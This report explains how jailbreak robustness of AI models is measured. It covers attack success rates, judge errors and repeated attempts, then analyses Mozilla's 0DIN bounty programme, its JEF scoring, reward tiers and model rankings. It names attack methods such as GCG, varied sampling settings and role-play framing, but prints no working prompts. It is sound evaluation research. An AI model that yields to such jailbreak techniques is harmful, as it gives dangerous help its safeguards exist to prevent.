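# Measuring jailbreak robustness with crowdsourced attacks and automated probes

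## What an attack success rate measures

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. These safeguards are mainly training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests and separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. Attacking a model to find where its safeguards fail is one form of red teaming, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Testers who quantify their results usually report an attack success rate (ASR).

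A jailbreak test needs goals, attacks and a judge. A goal is a harmful request that the attacker wants answered, such as a request for working malware. An attack is what the attacker adds or changes to get the answer, such as different wording, a fictional frame, a translation or sometimes a change to the model's settings. The judge decides whether a response counts as a success. It may be a person, another AI model, or a rule that looks for refusal phrases. An attack is static if its author fixed it in advance, and adaptive if a person or program revises it based on the model's responses.

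The data come from people and from software. The people attack models for money, prizes or curiosity, and choose their own targets and methods. The software, usually called a scanner, runs a chosen set of attacks on every model in a comparison. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes this automated approach as applying a library of attacks at scale to a corpus of harmful requests, to find out how often a model fails rather than whether it has a particular flaw. The bounty programme 0DIN uses both sources. People find attacks that nobody thought to put in a library, but they also concentrate on whatever pays or looks weak, so their success rate depends a good deal on who takes part. A scanner tests every model the same way, but it can find only what its designers chose to include.

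### The quantity behind the number

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare two ASRs. They start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages are indisputable as a description of the patients in the trial. But the claim that the new treatment is better concerns other patients, so it uses the percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the percentages would be estimates of different things, and a larger sample would not fix that. The paper argues that jailbreak studies commonly make this kind of mistake, which no serious medical study would make.

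The quantity that an ASR estimates is the attack success probability, written α. Three things fix it, and together they make up what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model:

- The success criterion, *s*, is an ideal ruling on whether a given response to a given request is behaviour that the developer wanted to prevent. An expert applying the company's written policy would come close to it.
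- The goal distribution, *D*, is the population of harmful requests that the tester cares about.
- The conditions, *C*, cover what attackers know and may do, including whether they can develop an attack on the target itself or must rely on transfer, meaning the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed against.

A real test has access to neither *s* nor *D*, so it uses a judge in place of *s* and a finite list of requests in place of *D*. The tester must also decide how to combine verdicts on single responses into one verdict per goal. The name "attack success rate" is misleading because most studies report the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Suppose three attack templates each work on a different third of the goals. The best single template scores 33%, but the score is 100% if a goal counts as achieved whenever any template works.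 Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known papers use the label "Top-1" for both calculations.

On this account, two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each ASR be a sound estimate of its own quantity. A precise measurement can still fail the first condition, since a tester could define bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" (the paper's example) and measure it perfectly. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

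The right quantity depends on the question. A buyer may want to know how often a model fails under attack, while a developer may want to know how much of its ordinary good behaviour survives. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore tests plain requests first and attacked ones afterwards, and treats baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as separate properties. A model with a poor baseline can lose less safety under attack than one with a good baseline. Comparisons between kinds of harm are even less reliable. If a model has a higher ASR for adult content than for crime, that may be because the requests about adult content were easier.

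### More attempts, higher rates

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues compares two attack methods from 2023. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's internals to search for a string of characters to append to a request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from the same year, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

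The two figures came from very different procedures. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge evaluated that response. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps and then sampled a single response.

The arithmetic of repetition shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a given goal succeeds, and *K* the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

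1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

At *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392 this comes to about 98%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So 0.89 is an estimate of how often at least one of 392 responses is a successful jailbreak, while 0.31 is an estimate of how often a single response is. GCG might still be the weaker method, but the published comparison can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 tries as well, using strings from successive steps of its search.

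The formula assumes that *p* stays the same from one attempt to the next, which is false of an adaptive attacker who learns from each refusal. It also applies to only one goal at a time, and *p* can differ between goals. For example, a model that always answers 20% of harmful requests and never answers the rest has an ASR of 20% whether the attacker gets one attempt or 49. A model that answers every harmful request one time in five also has an ASR of 20% with one attempt, but with 49 attempts its ASR is practically 100%.

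Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they reran the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses per request at each setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-response ASR stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but raised the chance from almost zero to a small one on others, and over 49 tries a small chance becomes much larger. The original authors had credited the settings themselves, but most of the gain seems to have come from combining the more random settings with many tries.

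An attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat the plain request with 50 tries, because repetition alone can produce a high ASR. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 tries per goal, but its baseline was the plain request asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues took the study's 160 requests and put each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2.0. The ASR was 0.83. In the earlier study, the best of the 17 methods scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Llama 2 7B is also old and small, so the result doesn't show how a current model would behave.

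The true figure behind the 0.83 is probably a good deal lower, though asking repeatedly clearly had some effect on its own. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the same model, asking 50 plain requests 100 times each at a lower temperature. A rule that checked only for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 100%, up from zero with one answer per request. A classifier released with the Generation Exploitation work, which was also the source of Chouldechova and colleagues' judge, gave 80%. A language model scoring how specific and convincing each answer was gave 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text with a few relevant words in it.

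Rankings can flip for the same reasons. On Vicuna, another small open model, Nguyen and colleagues first gave a fixed story template one response per goal and an automatic rewriting method up to 25, and rewriting led by 64% to 32%. When both could have at most five, the template led by 66% to 16%. (The second set-up also cut the number of separate searches that the rewriting method could start, so the count of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

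Researchers have proposed several ways to account for the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (2026) gives every attack the same allowance of calls to the target model and plots ASR at each number of calls up to that limit. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works nine times in ten would then score about 35% over ten attempts, compared with nearly 100% under the usual rule, which requires only one success. The strict rule is useful for judging whether an attack is dependable, but the usual rule is more relevant when a harm needs to happen only once.

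### Errors in the requests and the judge

Two tests that allow the same number of attempts can still mislead if the list of requests or the judge is poor. The list of 160 requests above is poor because many of them ask for things a developer would not want refused, such as tips on using adult dating apps. Answering these requests raises a model's ASR even though the model has done nothing wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests under "political activities" against OpenAI's usage policy of the time and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and not in two.

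The judge's errors have a simple formula. For one response per goal,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true attack success probability, the share of goals on which the attack really meets the success criterion. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly accepts. The first term is the contribution from real successes, and the second is the contribution from wrongly accepted failures. A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the expected ASR equals α.

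Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, with α = 0.5 for both, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The expected ASR is 0.46 for the first model and 0.60 for the second, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Anyone who ranks the models by ASR will wrongly call the second less safe, and being told that the judge was "80% accurate on both" will make them more confident in that ranking.

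Given the judge's error rates, solving the formula for the true success rate gives α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 0.5 for both models. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the error rates from a small set of responses with trusted labels, by counting how often the judge marks real successes and real failures as successes. Each model needs its own labeled responses because the judge's error rates differ between models. The labels matter most for models that are rarely jailbroken. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, for automated judges in general, an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. With the second model's error rates, a true rate of 5% would be measured as 33%.

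Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under GCG attack. By human labels, Llama 2 failed on 4.2% of requests and Llama 3 on 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the widely used HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool, largely because the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Two papers using these two judges could have published opposite rankings. However, the human labels came from a single annotator, and the HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a single judge than evidence that either judge is worse than the other.

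Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives far more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one in a hundred harmless responses as harmful, independently each time. Over 392 responses, a model that never complied would have a 98% chance of at least one recorded failure, by the same formula as before. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case where false positives determined the ranking of attacks. An attack that sends many randomly altered versions of a request had the highest raw ASR, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the share of marked responses that were actually harmful. Their remedy is to collect several marked responses for each goal before counting the attack as successful.

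Judges can also miss successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed the verdicts of chat models acting as judges 57% to 100% of the time. Such framing reversed a dedicated classifier's verdicts in at most 6.7% of cases. A model that complies while sounding reluctant may therefore score as more robust than it is.

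### Proving a flaw and estimating a rate

An attack success rate can be very poor evidence about rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of never appearing in a run of 520, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean run of that length, one with no failures, should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. If the higher rate is one in 100, a clean run moves the odds about fourteenfold towards the lower rate. If it is one in 1,000, the odds move by a factor of only 1.3. When the higher rate is below roughly 1.3 in 1,000, a single observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean run, though a clean run can be stronger evidence when failures are common.

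These calculations assume roughly independent trials, and skilled attackers can do much better than a fixed list of requests. In Kaur's example, if a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed requests. A campaign that would break 90% of both provides no evidence, despite its high ASR, because it succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models.

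A tester who only wants to know whether a flaw exists needs just one harmful response that others can reproduce and check, no matter how many attempts it took or how oddly the tester chose the goal. That response doesn't show how often the model would fail for anyone else. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this kind of red teaming, which they call an "existence proof", from their argument. It produces examples of bad behaviour and uncovers failures that nobody had thought to look for, but it doesn't need to produce a rate.

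## How the 0DIN bounty decides which jailbreaks count

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays outside researchers for finding flaws in other companies' AI models. It opened in June 2024 (Eddings, 2026, *0DIN Expands*). According to 0DIN's *SusFactor* product page, the programme has 2,718 researchers and 874 verified submissions, so at least two-thirds of the researchers have no verified submission.

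Some bounties don't accept jailbreaks. Google excluded them when it launched its AI bounty, partly because a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it. That makes the impact on users hard to assess, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. 0DIN does accept jailbreaks, and its rules for which ones to pay for shape the data it collects.

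### From abstract to payment

A researcher first picks a model and a protection to break. In its terms, updated in October 2026, 0DIN recommends sending a short abstract that outlines the flaw and lists the affected models before sending the full report. Within three business days, staff say whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much 0DIN would pay for it. The researcher can then send the details or drop the matter.

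0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* also tells researchers to run their jailbreak through the programme's standard tests and include the results. Researchers can therefore keep adjusting an attack until it reaches a passing score before submitting it. Chouldechova and colleagues would call such a report an existence proof, because it shows that the attack can succeed but doesn't give a success rate.

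During triage, 0DIN runs every submitted prompt against all the models in scope, according to *0DIN’s Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025). This step matters for measurement because it turns a report about one model into a transfer test on all the others. But the prompt is not adapted to each model, so a model can pass just because the researcher tuned the wording to a different model.

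Staff aim to validate a report within two weeks, and the researcher must keep the details confidential in the meantime. Once the two sides agree on a contract, 0DIN tries to notify the vendor and promises to submit payment within 30 days, after seeing the researcher's government identification. It publishes a flaw in a model only when it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page has listed 92 findings as public and 767 as hidden, so outsiders can inspect about a tenth of the collection, probably the most outdated part.

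0DIN's rules for duplicate reports depend on the severity of the flaw. For a low-severity flaw, the first reporter gets the full bounty, the second gets 50%, the third gets 20% and later ones get only credit. For anything more serious, the first reporter splits the bounty with anyone who reports the same flaw within seven days. If the reports differ in quality, 0DIN bases the split on the weaker one and pays the author of the better report something extra. A duplicate that arrives after the seven days doesn't meet the general requirement that a finding be previously unreported.

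0DIN can reject a report because it is out of scope, impossible to reproduce, a duplicate or below the threshold, so a high rejection rate wouldn't show that researchers had tried and failed to break a model. Many rejected reports may be noise. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says that the ratio of valid to invalid reports in the security company's own programme has always been fairly low, and that AI has made the problem dramatically worse. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because invalid AI-generated ones had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

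0DIN's terms set four reward tiers, with maximums of $500 for low severity, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. As of June 2026, its *Program Scope* listed a price for each kind of flaw in a model. 0DIN uses "guardrail jailbreak" for what this report calls a jailbreak.

| Flaw | Listed reward |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of the model's weights | $15,000 |
| Manipulation of content that the model takes in or produces | $5,000 |
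| Escape from the environment where the model runs code | $2,500 |
| Guardrail jailbreak | $500 to $1,000 |
| Extraction of the hidden system prompt | $100 |

The same page marks prompt extraction "N/A" for every model it lists, so jailbreaks appear to be the lowest-paid flaw that 0DIN buys. The terms allow a jailbreak's starting severity to be anywhere from low to high, so an exceptional one could earn more than the listed price. All bounties are at 0DIN's discretion.

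### The reward threshold

0DIN scores jailbreaks with its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). JEF's standard tests score a single response from 0 to 100%, and its formula rates a whole jailbreak from 0 to 10. The reward threshold applies to the test scores.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* page lists five tests, covering methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent, anthrax and the text of a Harry Potter book. A program scores each response. For the book, it measures how much of the response overlaps with a reference passage, and for the other subjects, it checks for technical details that a real answer would contain. The threshold is 80% for the book and 70% for the others.

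A judge like this costs little to run and always gives the same verdict for the same response. Its main weakness is that a response could contain the expected details and still be useless. 0DIN has tightened the tests to reduce some of these false positives. For example, the methamphetamine test no longer gives credit for details that a model mentions while refusing. OpenAI's moderation tool made the same mistake in Wan and colleagues' comparison of judges.

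In July 2025, Figueroa summarized the rule as giving a reward to a submission if any in-scope model scored 70% or higher. The full rules have more conditions, including that a jailbreak must now work on at least one model other than Grok (made by xAI), Mistral and Command R (made by Cohere), because 0DIN has found these models too willing to break content policies. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which introduced JEF, applied a similar condition only to the drug and copyright tests, and also excluded models from China.

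In March 2026 the programme began requiring jailbreaks to work in at least two of the tested content categories. Mozilla raised its standards for Firefox reports the same month, also asking for better quality and more novelty (*Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*, 2026). Eddings explains that a jailbreak confined to one category probably exploits a narrow gap in a model's fine-tuning, which the vendor can patch, while one that works in several categories suggests a structural weakness. This reasoning makes sense for a buyer with a limited budget, but the rule also excludes a jailbreak that only gets a model to give nerve-agent instructions, which is still a serious failure.

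The threshold also hides partial failures. In its introduction to JEF, 0DIN reports testing 15 models with a jailbreak that the security firm HiddenLayer had published. 0DIN counted any score of at least 20% as a successful attack, but required 70% or 80% for a bounty.

| Test | Models scoring at least 20% | Models reaching the reward threshold | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine | 9 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 77% |
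| Nerve agent | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 37% |
| Copyrighted text | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | under 1% |

On the methamphetamine test, the jailbreak therefore defeated 60% of the models by one cut-off and 13% by the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 both scored 68%, so a bounty hunter who had tested only those two would not have qualified for a payment.

Even the two passes depended on 0DIN using each model's highest score from repeated runs. Both models that passed had average scores below 70%. GPT-4.5, for example, averaged 49% with a best run of 73%. If 0DIN had used averages, no model would have reached the threshold and the jailbreak would have earned nothing. 0DIN called the jailbreak "a substantial discovery", but it would probably fail the current two-category rule too, since it reached the threshold in only one category.

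0DIN's *Jailbreak Feed*, a subscription service, includes JEF scores for each model, so a buyer can see when an accepted jailbreak partly worked on other models. Partial results are lost when a jailbreak doesn't reach the threshold on any model. The threshold may not be absolute, though, since one public disclosure is a low-severity jailbreak with a maximum score of 45.

### The severity score

The JEF formula is meant to do for jailbreaks what the Common Vulnerability Scoring System does for software flaws, which is to give people a shared number for deciding what to fix first. 0DIN takes a weighted average of four variables and multiplies it by ten, which comes to

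JEF score = 2.5 BV + 1.5 BM + 3 RT + 3 FD.

Each of the four variables runs from 0 to 1:

- BV, the vendor blast radius, is the share of vendors with at least one affected model.
- BM, the model blast radius, is the share of models affected.
- RT, retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works. It is 0 for a jailbreak that works on only one kind of content.
- FD, fidelity, is the average quality of the output, taken from the test scores.

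0DIN's example is a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. The vendors contribute 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 points, the models 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, the subjects 3 × 0.667 = 2 and the fidelity 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, for a total of 6.95. (The original post gave 6.77 for the same inputs, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

The example leaves out the caps. 0DIN's current page lists caps of 5 vendors and 45 models but doesn't explain exactly how they work. In the HiddenLayer case, the jailbreak affected 9 of the 15 models tested, and 0DIN, which then capped models at 10, calculated BM as 9/10. The jailbreak also affected 5 of 7 vendors, and BV was 5/5. So the cap replaces the number tested as the denominator. The caps raised the jailbreak's score from about 5.9 to 7.06.

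If the cap of 45 works the same way, the 7 models in 0DIN's example give a BM of 7/45, or 0.156. The model term falls from 1.05 to 0.23 and the score from 6.95 to about 6.1. The cap may instead be only an upper limit on the number of models tested, in which case a jailbreak tried on ten models would keep its BM of 0.7. The two readings give similar scores if 0DIN does run every submission on every model in scope, since the June 2026 list named 41 models, close to the cap.

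The caps have also changed. The notes to 0DIN's JEF software give 5 vendors and 10 models, and an earlier version of 0DIN's JEF page gave 6 and 15. The example jailbreak scores 6.95 with caps of 5 and 10, 6.35 with caps of 6 and 15, and 6.13 with the current caps. Working on 2 of 5 subjects instead of 2 of 3 lowers the score by another 0.8 points, about as much as the changes in caps. JEF scores from different dates are therefore not comparable unless someone recalculates them with the same denominators.

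The fidelity calculation has a flaw that can raise a jailbreak's severity score when the jailbreak does worse. In the HiddenLayer case, 0DIN averaged only the successful attacks, meaning those that scored at least 20%. The weakest of these was a 23% on the methamphetamine test. If that model had scored 19%, it would have dropped out of the average, and fidelity would have risen by about two percentage points. With a cap of 45, that gain outweighs the loss of one affected model, so the severity score would have risen, though only by about 0.02 points.

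A jailbreak that misses the reward threshold can score higher on the formula than one that meets it. A jailbreak that gets 65% on every test from every model would score 8.95 but miss every threshold. Another that gets 80% on two of the five tests, from a single model, would score about 4.1 and could qualify for payment. A security team would surely want to hear about the first one sooner.

JEF can still be useful for sorting a queue of reports, which is what 0DIN built it for. Thal (2026) says in *JEF Framework Expansion* that the programme uses it to triage hundreds of submissions a month. But the weights are a judgment about priorities, and a JEF score describes one jailbreak, so it provides very little evidence of how often a given model fails.

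### Where the money sends people

The scope rules differ by vendor. As of June 2026, 0DIN did not accept illicit-substance jailbreaks of any Claude model, which removed two of the five tests. For Grok, Amazon's Nova, IBM's Granite and NVIDIA's NeMo Megatron, it excluded both illicit-substance and copyright jailbreaks, leaving only the nerve agent and anthrax tests. The OpenAI, Google and Meta models had neither exclusion.

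0DIN says it discounts Grok because Grok is too easy to break, but its scope page gives no reason for discounting Claude. A researcher with a new drug-related jailbreak has a financial motive to develop it on an OpenAI or Google model, but not on Claude or Grok. Running each submission on all models partly corrects this imbalance, because a jailbreak built for one model also gets tried on the others, but it can't correct for attacks that nobody developed. A count of paid jailbreaks by vendor would therefore be misleading and could make the permissive models look better than they are.

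Prices also affect which attacks people work on. The programme lists ordinary jailbreaks at $500 to $1,000 and pays nothing for rejected ones. In March 2026, it also began accepting attacks on AI agents that lead to stolen data, altered files or unauthorised commands. It rates unauthorised execution as high to severe, with maximum rewards of $5,000 to $15,000. Anyone with the skills for both kinds of work has a good reason to give up on ordinary jailbreaks, so a fall in jailbreak reports after that date could just mean that the best people had switched to attacking agents.

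0DIN says its rewards are tied to potential for real-world harm, "not technical novelty", but a finding must still be original, non-public and effective against the latest generation of models to earn a reward. A well-known jailbreak that still works on a new model earns nothing, even though it may be the one most attackers would try. 0DIN's scanner partly fills this gap by rerunning validated jailbreaks.

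The software notes for JEF also exclude role-play attacks, a large group, because their variations are endless and hard to tell apart. It's unclear how strictly this exclusion applies, since the quick-start guide gives a fictional scenario as an example of a technique and the HiddenLayer jailbreak used role play.

Researchers in software bounty programmes seem to respond strongly to novelty. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied public programmes on the platform HackerOne. It found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, so a programme needs a steady supply of new people with different skills. New programmes drew researchers away from older ones. The probability of finding bugs fell with time since launch, *t*, roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, even though bugs found later paid more on average.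 At that rate, a programme ten times as old produces discoveries about 40% as fast.

If AI models follow the same pattern, researchers will report many jailbreaks soon after a model is released, then fewer as they run out of ideas and turn to the next release. 0DIN's requirement that jailbreaks affect the latest generation would strengthen this effect. A drop in reports would then be weak evidence that a vendor had improved its safeguards. The comparison with HackerOne isn't exact, because its researchers were moving between companies' programmes, while 0DIN's move between models within one programme, and a single jailbreak may work on several models.

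### Estimating the jailbreaks that nobody has reported

Duplicate reports to a bounty programme could in principle be used to estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered, through a method called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch and see what share is marked. With jailbreaks, a duplicate report would correspond to a marked fish caught again.

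Suppose two groups of researchers attack the same model for a month without contact. Group A finds 40 jailbreaks, group B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Group B has found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If A's list is a fair sample of all the jailbreaks that exist, B has found about 30% of the total, which makes the total about 100. In general,

estimated total = (*A* × *B*) / *overlap* = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

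Together, the groups have found 58 different jailbreaks, so about 42 remain. This estimate depends heavily on how many jailbreaks both groups found. If that number were 6 instead of 12, the estimated total would be 200 instead of 100.

The calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that group B is no more likely to find a jailbreak that A found than one that A missed. Neither assumption is realistic. Some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others, and both groups will tend to find the easy ones. Suppose there are 300 jailbreaks, 20 easy and 280 hard, and each group has a 60% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Each group finds 40 on average, with about 10 in common, so together they find about 70. The formula gives a total of 160, which implies that 90 remain undiscovered, when 230 actually do.

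Shared techniques make the underestimate worse. Researchers read the same published work, and 0DIN's researchers join the same Discord server, so a duplicate may mean only that two people learned the same trick. Unequal skill can make the underestimate even worse. If a novice finds 10 jailbreaks, and an expert finds those 10 and 30 others, the formula gives a total of 40 and implies that nothing is left to find, even though the overlap shows only that the expert can do everything the novice can.

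Bounty rules introduce errors in the opposite direction. A researcher who expects to lose money on duplicates will look where others aren't looking, and may not submit a technique that seems too obvious. That lowers the recorded overlap and raises the estimate. Because the errors run in both directions, it is hard to say whether an estimate from 0DIN's records would be too high or too low.

The same jailbreak technique can appear in thousands of wordings, and 0DIN has to decide which of them are duplicates. A stricter definition of "duplicate" would reduce the overlap and increase the estimated total, even if the model stayed the same. The population of jailbreaks also changes whenever a vendor updates its safeguards.

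A bounty programme could get a more useful estimate by running a separate exercise. It would give two groups of similar skill the same unchanging model and the same fixed period, keep the groups apart, and pay in full for duplicates. Even then, the estimate would cover only jailbreaks that people like them could find and that met the programme's threshold.

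## How 0DIN turns bounty findings into a model ranking

0DIN also turns its bounty findings into an automated test, using a scanner it launched in July 2025. According to *ODIN Product Launch* (Figueroa, 2025), a jailbreak appears in 0DIN's subscription feed within hours of being validated. The scanner then converts it into a probe, a stored attack that it can run against any model, and repeats the probe on a schedule from hourly to weekly. 0DIN runs its probes against the leading models and publishes a ranking of them based on the results.

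0DIN's staff help decide which findings become probes. In March 2026, 0DIN said that every probe in its library started as a researcher's submission and that its triage team turns submissions into probes "where appropriate". It did not say what makes a submission appropriate. By September it reported rejecting 83% of submissions, so at most about a sixth could have become probes.

Shared identifiers connect some of 0DIN's probes to its bounty findings. The *grok-4-20* scorecard lists 21 probes with especially high success rates, and at least four of them have the same identifiers as bounty findings that 0DIN has made public. The same is true of at least three of the 26 probes on the *claude 4 5 haiku* scorecard.

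The scanner is therefore not an independent check on the bounty. If bounty hunters mostly attack one vendor's models, the scanner will fill up with attacks suited to those models, and the two sources will agree for that reason alone. The scanner does show how a jailbreak performs on models its author never tried, and whether it still works months later. But it gives no evidence about attacks that nobody submitted, or that 0DIN rejected because of its scope rules or reward threshold.

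Outsiders can't easily repeat the test. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the free version of the scanner has 179 community probes and six from the bounty, while paying customers get nearly 500 more that 0DIN has not yet disclosed. The community probes come from garak, an open-source scanner created by a team at NVIDIA, so the free version is mostly a different test from the one behind 0DIN's ranking.

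### The 2025 ranking

In July 2025, when the library had just over 450 probes, Figueroa listed the five models with the fewest working jailbreaks. OpenAI's o4-mini had 6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had 21, OpenAI's GPT-4o had 28, Claude Opus 4 had 38 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 82. These counts are roughly 1% to 18% of the probes. All five models are now old, so the list is mainly of historical interest.

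Figueroa also described each model's safeguards and gave them as the reasons for its result. The counts can't support these explanations because the five models differ in almost everything. To show that a safeguard helped, 0DIN would have to compare a model with and without it, or compare many models that differ in little else.

Some of the explanations also fit the counts badly. Figueroa called Opus 4 a "fortress" because Anthropic had released it under its strictest safety tier, but Sonnet 4, released under a lower tier, had little more than half as many working jailbreaks. The post partly attributes GPT-4o's 28 jailbreaks to its audio channel but gives no evidence that any of them used audio. It also cites another company's test in which Sonnet 3.7 blocked all 37 attacks, although 0DIN's own scanner had found 82 that worked on that model. Both results could be correct, since the two tests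 used different attacks.

### The 2026 ranking

0DIN now ranks models by ASR, with the most vulnerable first. The latest available version of 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, from September 10, 2026, covers 26 models. These are the top five:

| Model | Successful probes | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 492 of 1,385 | 35.5% | 33.0% to 38.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 465 of 1,385 | 33.6% | 31.1% to 36.1% |
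| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 309 of 1,683 | 18.4% | 16.5% to 20.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 278 of 1,598 | 17.4% | 15.5% to 19.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 187 of 1,385 | 13.5% | 11.7% to 15.3% |

The intervals are not 0DIN's. They come from the usual formula for a proportion,

ASR ± 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of probes. The formula treats the probes as a random sample from a larger population of similar attacks. On that assumption, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 are too close to separate, and so are Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The gap between the top two and the other three is much too large to be chance.

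The real uncertainty is larger because the probes aren't independent. The library has 1,697 unique probes, but 0DIN has only 874 verified submissions, so many findings probably appear in several versions. If every finding supplied two probes that always succeeded or failed together, the intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide.

The models were also tested on different numbers of probes, with 1,683 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1,385 for GPT-5.4. Suppose Gemini's probes included all of GPT-5.4's. If none of the 298 extra probes worked, Gemini's rate on the shared ones would be 309 out of 1,385, or 22%. If all the extra probes worked, only 11 successes would be left, and the rate would be under 1%. GPT-5.4 does worse than Gemini either way. But Claude 4.5 Haiku's 13.5% falls inside that range and inside the equivalent range for GPT-5 mini, which is 5% to 20%, so the bottom three could come out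 in a different order on a common set of probes.

It is also unclear what counts as a successful probe. 0DIN's *Core Concepts*, part of the scanner's documentation, defines ASR as the share of attempts that succeed and says that each probe makes 16 attempts by default, but the ranking counts probes. If a single success in 16 is enough, an attack that works on 5% of attempts would count as successful 56% of the time. The risk labels differ too. GPT-5.4's 36% is "High" in the ranking but would be "Moderate" under the documentation, where "High" starts at 40%.

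The same page ranks model families in the order Grok, Flash, Haiku, Sonnet and GPT. GPT-5.4 is therefore the most jailbroken model in a family that comes fifth. 0DIN doesn't explain how it combines models into a family, but other members probably lower GPT's figure. 0DIN's *openai-gpt-5-nano* and *openai-gpt-5-pro* scorecards give rates of 2.2% and 4.0%. Pooling every scan of GPT-5 mini, nano and pro gives 6.7%, well below mini's 17.4%, because 0DIN has scanned the resistant pro version most often. Product names also affect the ranking, since OpenAI's large and small models all count as GPT, while Anthropic's are split between Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

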